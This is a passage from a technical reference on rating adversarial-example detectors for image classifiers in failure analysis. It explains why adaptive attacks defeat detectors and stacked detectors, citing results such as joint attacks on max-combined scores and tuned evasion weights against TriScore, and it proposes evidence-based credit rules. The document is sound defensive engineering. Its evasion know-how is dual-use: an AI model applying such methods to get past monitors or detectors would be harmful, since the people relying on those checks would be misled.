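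Benchmarks also contain a much larger share of novel inputs than most products receive. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 uploads show the wrong part of the body. With the rates above, the detector would catch 54 of them and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 94 would be right. Physicians might soon learn to dismiss the alarms. A team can measure the real rates by running the detector silently for a few months and having people check the alarms and a random sample of accepted inputs.

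### An average that the attacker controls

It is tempting to combine the rates for novel and attacked inputs into one figure. If attacks cause a share q of the dangerous failures, then

average coverage = (1 − q) · 0.54 + q · 0.12

This gives 50% when q is 0.1 and 33% when q is 0.5. The result is a poor basis for credit because the attacker determines q. For years q may be zero, then jump when somebody publishes a working attack.

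Average coverage also doesn't show how much the number of failures grows. Suppose a service has 100 dangerous failures a year from novel inputs, of which 46 are silent. If an attacker adds another 100 and the detector misses 88 of them, there are now 134 silent failures. That is nearly three times as many as before, although average coverage has only fallen from 54% to 33%.

Attackers can also improve their methods. The attack behind the 12% figure targeted GEN and did not account for ROSS's noisy copies. A better attack can lower the detection rate, and attackers who don't find one can reuse the old attack. Apart from sampling error, a rate measured under attack is therefore an upper bound on coverage.

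An average can lead engineers to choose the wrong detector. ROSS has an adjustable noise level, and the table shows the coverage at four settings with a budget of 8/255.

| Noise level | Novel inputs | Attacked inputs | Average, q = 0.1 | Average, q = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.025 | 68% | 4% | 61% | 36% |
| 0.05 | 64% | 15% | 59% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 54% | 12% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.25 | 18% | 16% | 18% | 17% |

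A team that expects one failure in ten to come from an attack would pick a noise level of 0.025, the setting with the least protection against attacks, while a team that expects one in two would pick 0.05. Neither team can justify its choice with a measured q, because past attacks don't limit future ones.

The separate rates are more informative. A level of 0.05 does better than 0.1 on both novel and attacked inputs, although Stoica and colleagues used 0.1 in their main tests. The AUROC under attack was better at 0.1, which is another reason to evaluate a detector at the threshold it will use.

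### From evidence to credit

The next table is this reference's own proposal and doesn't come from any standard. It covers the adaptive row only.

| Evidence | Credit against adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- |
| No adaptive test, or a test with a weak attack | None |
| A sound attack that usually succeeds | None |
| Several sound attacks that usually fail | Lowest detection rate found, rated one step worse, if the attacker can't choose the starting input |
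| A certificate at the product's threshold | Certified rate, for changes within the proven budget, under the same condition |

An attack is sound if it passes the checks for a poor search, such as whether it follows the gradient of the deployed score and finds planted examples. By that measure, ROSS belongs in the first row of the table, because its adaptive attack did worse than the simpler one. The third row has an extra step because a better attack may exist, and later teams have found one for most of the detectors that once looked robust.

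The condition about the starting input matters because attackers can test their attacks before using them. Suppose a detector stops 90 of 100 attacks in the laboratory. An attacker with a copy of the system can run all 100 privately and use one of the ten that succeed, so the detector catches almost none of the attacks in deployment. The 90% is meaningful only if the attacker needs a wrong result for one particular input, such as a certain patient's scan, and can't swap it for an easier one.

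The same selection defeats a certificate that covers only some inputs, but not a detector that flags every image whose label it can't prove stable. If its false alarms are acceptable for the product, such a detector could earn a very good rating for label-changing attacks within its budget on images the classifier originally labeled correctly. Attacks outside the budget would need a separate row with no credit.

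A lack of adaptive evidence doesn't affect the other rows. For ordinary errors and novel inputs, the analyst can still use coverage measured on field data. In the unaware row, the analyst can use the lowest detection rate over the standard attacks, provided they state why they expect some attackers to ignore the detector.

### Whether a beatable detector deserves something

Many engineers will find a credit of "none" too harsh, since security teams still count locks and passwords, which also fail against a determined expert. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, provide good evidence for both sides. Their detector, TriScore, combines three signals from an ImageNet classifier, and they attacked it on four networks with a budget of 4/255. The table shows the share of images that the network mislabelled and the detector accepted, when the detector falsely flags 5% of clean images.

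| Network | Unaware attack | Best adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 96% |
| RegNet | 45% | 97% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33% | 87% |
| Swin-T | 16% | 99% |

The middle column supports partial credit. On Swin-T, five of six unaware attacks failed, and some real attackers are careless or rely on tools they don't understand. The phishing attackers, for instance, used no optimisation. A detector of this kind is also still useful for novel inputs, which is why Lorenz and colleagues don't regard resistance to adaptive attacks as the ultimate goal.

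Detectors can also make attacks harder. On MNIST, dropout and the density detector forced Carlini and Wagner to make changes that a person might notice. If somebody looks at each input, an attacker might have to give up or take a greater risk of being caught.

But the added difficulty often makes little practical difference to the attacker. On CIFAR-10, the larger changes that dropout required were still invisible. TriScore's attackers needed no extra distortion, since both attacks used the same budget and the same 40 steps. They only had to find the right weight for evading the detector relative to fooling the classifier, and five trials were enough. Weights of 0.25 and 0.5 worked best, while weights of 2 and 4 succeeded on only 15% to 31% of images.

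The attacker also has to make this effort only once, as with the published sticker design. The detector's apparent strength against unaware attacks may also not last. A team that chose its network by the unaware test would have picked Swin-T, which had the best result on that test but the worst against adaptive attacks.

Partial credit is reasonable in two places. The unaware row can use the measured rate. If the detector forces attackers to spend more time or buy equipment, the feasibility rating for designing the attack can reflect that, but the rating for copying it cannot. Neither kind of credit justifies a better detection rating in the adaptive row. Assuming that, say, 80% of attackers are careless would bring back the problem with q, because attackers can change that share whenever they like.

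### Stacked detectors

Another common proposal is to combine several weak detectors and raise the alarm if any of them does. Their miss rates can't simply be multiplied when an attack searches for an input that all of them accept, because the misses are then not independent. Multiplying may be roughly right for random hardware faults, but for three detectors that each miss 20% of attacks, it would wrongly give a combined miss rate of only 0.2³, or 0.8%, and a D well below 10.

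He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested the idea with three detectors that Carlini and Wagner had also studied: the separate detection network, the inner-layer detector and the density detector. The combined score was simply the highest of the three:

D(x) = max( D₁(x), D₂(x), D₃(x) )

If D is below the alarm threshold, so are all three detectors' scores. The attacker can therefore put D into the combined function G from the joint attack and attack the three detectors as if they were one. On CIFAR-10, the required distortion rose from 0.11 without a defence to 0.18 with all three detectors, and the changes remained invisible.

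He and colleagues then checked whether images made to evade one detector would also evade the others.

| Attack made for | Evades separate network | Evades inner-layer detector | Evades density detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate network | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The density detector added almost nothing to either of the two neural networks. Each network caught about half of the images made to evade the other, but those attackers hadn't been trying to evade both.

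Designers sometimes combine detectors chosen to cover each other's weaknesses, which should make the combination harder to beat. Feature squeezing compares the network's answers for an original image, a blurred copy and a copy with fewer colours. Blurring is meant to remove large changes to a few pixels, and colour reduction to remove small changes to many. On MNIST, He and colleagues needed 23% more distortion to beat the combination than to beat colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10 they needed less distortion for the combination (0.601) than for colour reduction alone (0.945). An image that passes the combined check will normally also fool the network after colour reduction, so the 0.945 probably reflects a weak search for the smallest distortion. The attacked CIFAR-10 images also produced less disagreement than the originals, averaging 0.168 compared with 0.225, so they passed the check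 more easily.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which concerns attacks on language models, argues that stacking signals with independent mechanisms makes evasion strictly harder, because an attacker has to satisfy all of them at once. Adding a detector can only shrink the set of inputs that pass, but the argument doesn't show that the set shrinks by much, and an attacker needs only one input in it.

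TriScore is a direct test because it combines three quite different signals: the size of the logits, how close the image is to a class boundary, and whether the prediction survives a flip and a slight crop. Gursoy and Mansard hoped that an attacker would find it hard to satisfy all three. The images that evaded TriScore also evaded five other common detectors at least 99% of the time, although they had not been optimised against those five, so adding those detectors to the stack would have made practically no difference. *A Few Large Shifts* squares two scores and adds them, so that an unusually low value raises suspicion as well as a high one. This blocks an attacker who pushes a score too far, but the combination withstood only about a fifth of joint attacks.

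Comparing the outputs of different tasks may be more promising. Chen and colleagues, whose monitor compares boxes with outlines, also tried an attack whose objective was the sum of the two networks' losses. Larger changes made the two outputs agree less, so a stronger attack was easier to catch. But the objective did not reward agreement, and an attacker who knew about the monitor would add a term that did.

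Stacking detectors also makes the false-alarm row worse. Three detectors that each raise false alarms on 5% of clean inputs can together reject up to 15% of them, and an attacker who wants to trigger the fallback has to set off only the weakest detector. Lorenz and colleagues warn that combining techniques may give attackers more to attack. The analyst should therefore treat a stack as one detector and rate it by an attack on its final decision. The analyst can multiply the individual miss rates only for causes that don't react to the detectors, and only after checking that the misses are independent.

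### Measures that an attacker can't optimise away

If the detector gets no credit in the adaptive row, the team has to reduce the risk in another way. *Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that the defences that last rely on properties an attacker can't easily manipulate, such as where a text came from. The same idea works for images.

Controlling who supplies the inputs is usually the strongest option. If the hospital's scanner signs each file digitally, the upload service can reject any file altered afterwards, whatever pixels the attacker chose. The chance of missing an altered file then depends on the signature and the protection of its key, and a neural network's gradient doesn't help the attacker. The signature check can have its own detection rating. It doesn't protect against someone who controls the scanner, or against an object placed in front of the lens, so those cases need their own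 rows.

A second sensor or other source of information can be given detection credit if the attacker's change doesn't affect it. A sticker on a stop sign doesn't alter a map that lists the stop signs along a route, though the map will miss temporary signs at roadworks. The case for credit is weaker for a camera and a laser scanner that observe the same object, because one specially shaped traffic cone fooled both. The team should test the two with a joint attack before counting them as independent, just as it would test two detectors.

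Query limits help only against attackers who have to learn from the system's answers. Someone who can train a good substitute network may need no queries. The attack on Blacklight needed so few queries that a limit per account achieves little if new accounts are free. A strict limit, with identity checks on new accounts, can still make an attack less feasible when the network is secret and hard to imitate.

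Most of these measures make an attack less likely but do not change the detector's rating. The analyst should record them under the likelihood rating, with the name of whoever maintains them. Otherwise a later reader may think the detector provides the protection and remove the locked housing or the identity check.

### When a rating expires

A detection rating describes one version of a system and the attacks known at the time. Several ordinary events make it invalid.

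Retraining the classifier is the most obvious reason to retest the detector, because a detector's results depend on the network it is attached to, as TriScore's did. Replacing the detector's own network or the software that resizes the images also calls for a new test.

Changing the threshold affects every row of the failure analysis. Engineers often raise it after release because users complain about false alarms, and this lowers coverage of both novel and attacked inputs. Other settings can matter as much. Reducing ROSS's noise level from 0.1 to 0.025, for example, would raise coverage of novel inputs from 54% to 68% but lower coverage of attacked inputs from 12% to 4%. Stoica and colleagues think their reference level needs recalibrating only when the familiar task changes significantly. That may be enough to keep the false alarm rate near 5%, but the miss rate also depends on the unfamiliar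 inputs, which can change while the task stays the same.

A published attack on the detector, or on a close relative of it, removes the detection credit in the adaptive row and raises the feasibility of copying the attack. Software companies usually learn of such weaknesses from public databases, but these cover machine learning poorly. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) notes that MITRE, the organisation behind a widely used list of software weaknesses, had published one entry on adversarial machine learning. The entry, CWE-1039, describes recognition systems that don't adequately detect or handle adversarial changes to their inputs. Nearly every image classifier has this type of weakness, so a team can't learn from the entry that someone has broken its particular detector. The team therefore needs someone to follow the research papers and published attack code.

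The conditions for excluding attack rows can also stop holding. A factory that starts buying parts from outside, or connects its camera computer to a network, has to put back the rows it had excluded on those grounds. When any of these events occurs, the team should withdraw the affected credit immediately and restore it only after a new test. If the team waits until it has reproduced a published attack, the old rating stays in force during the weeks when that attack is easiest to copy.
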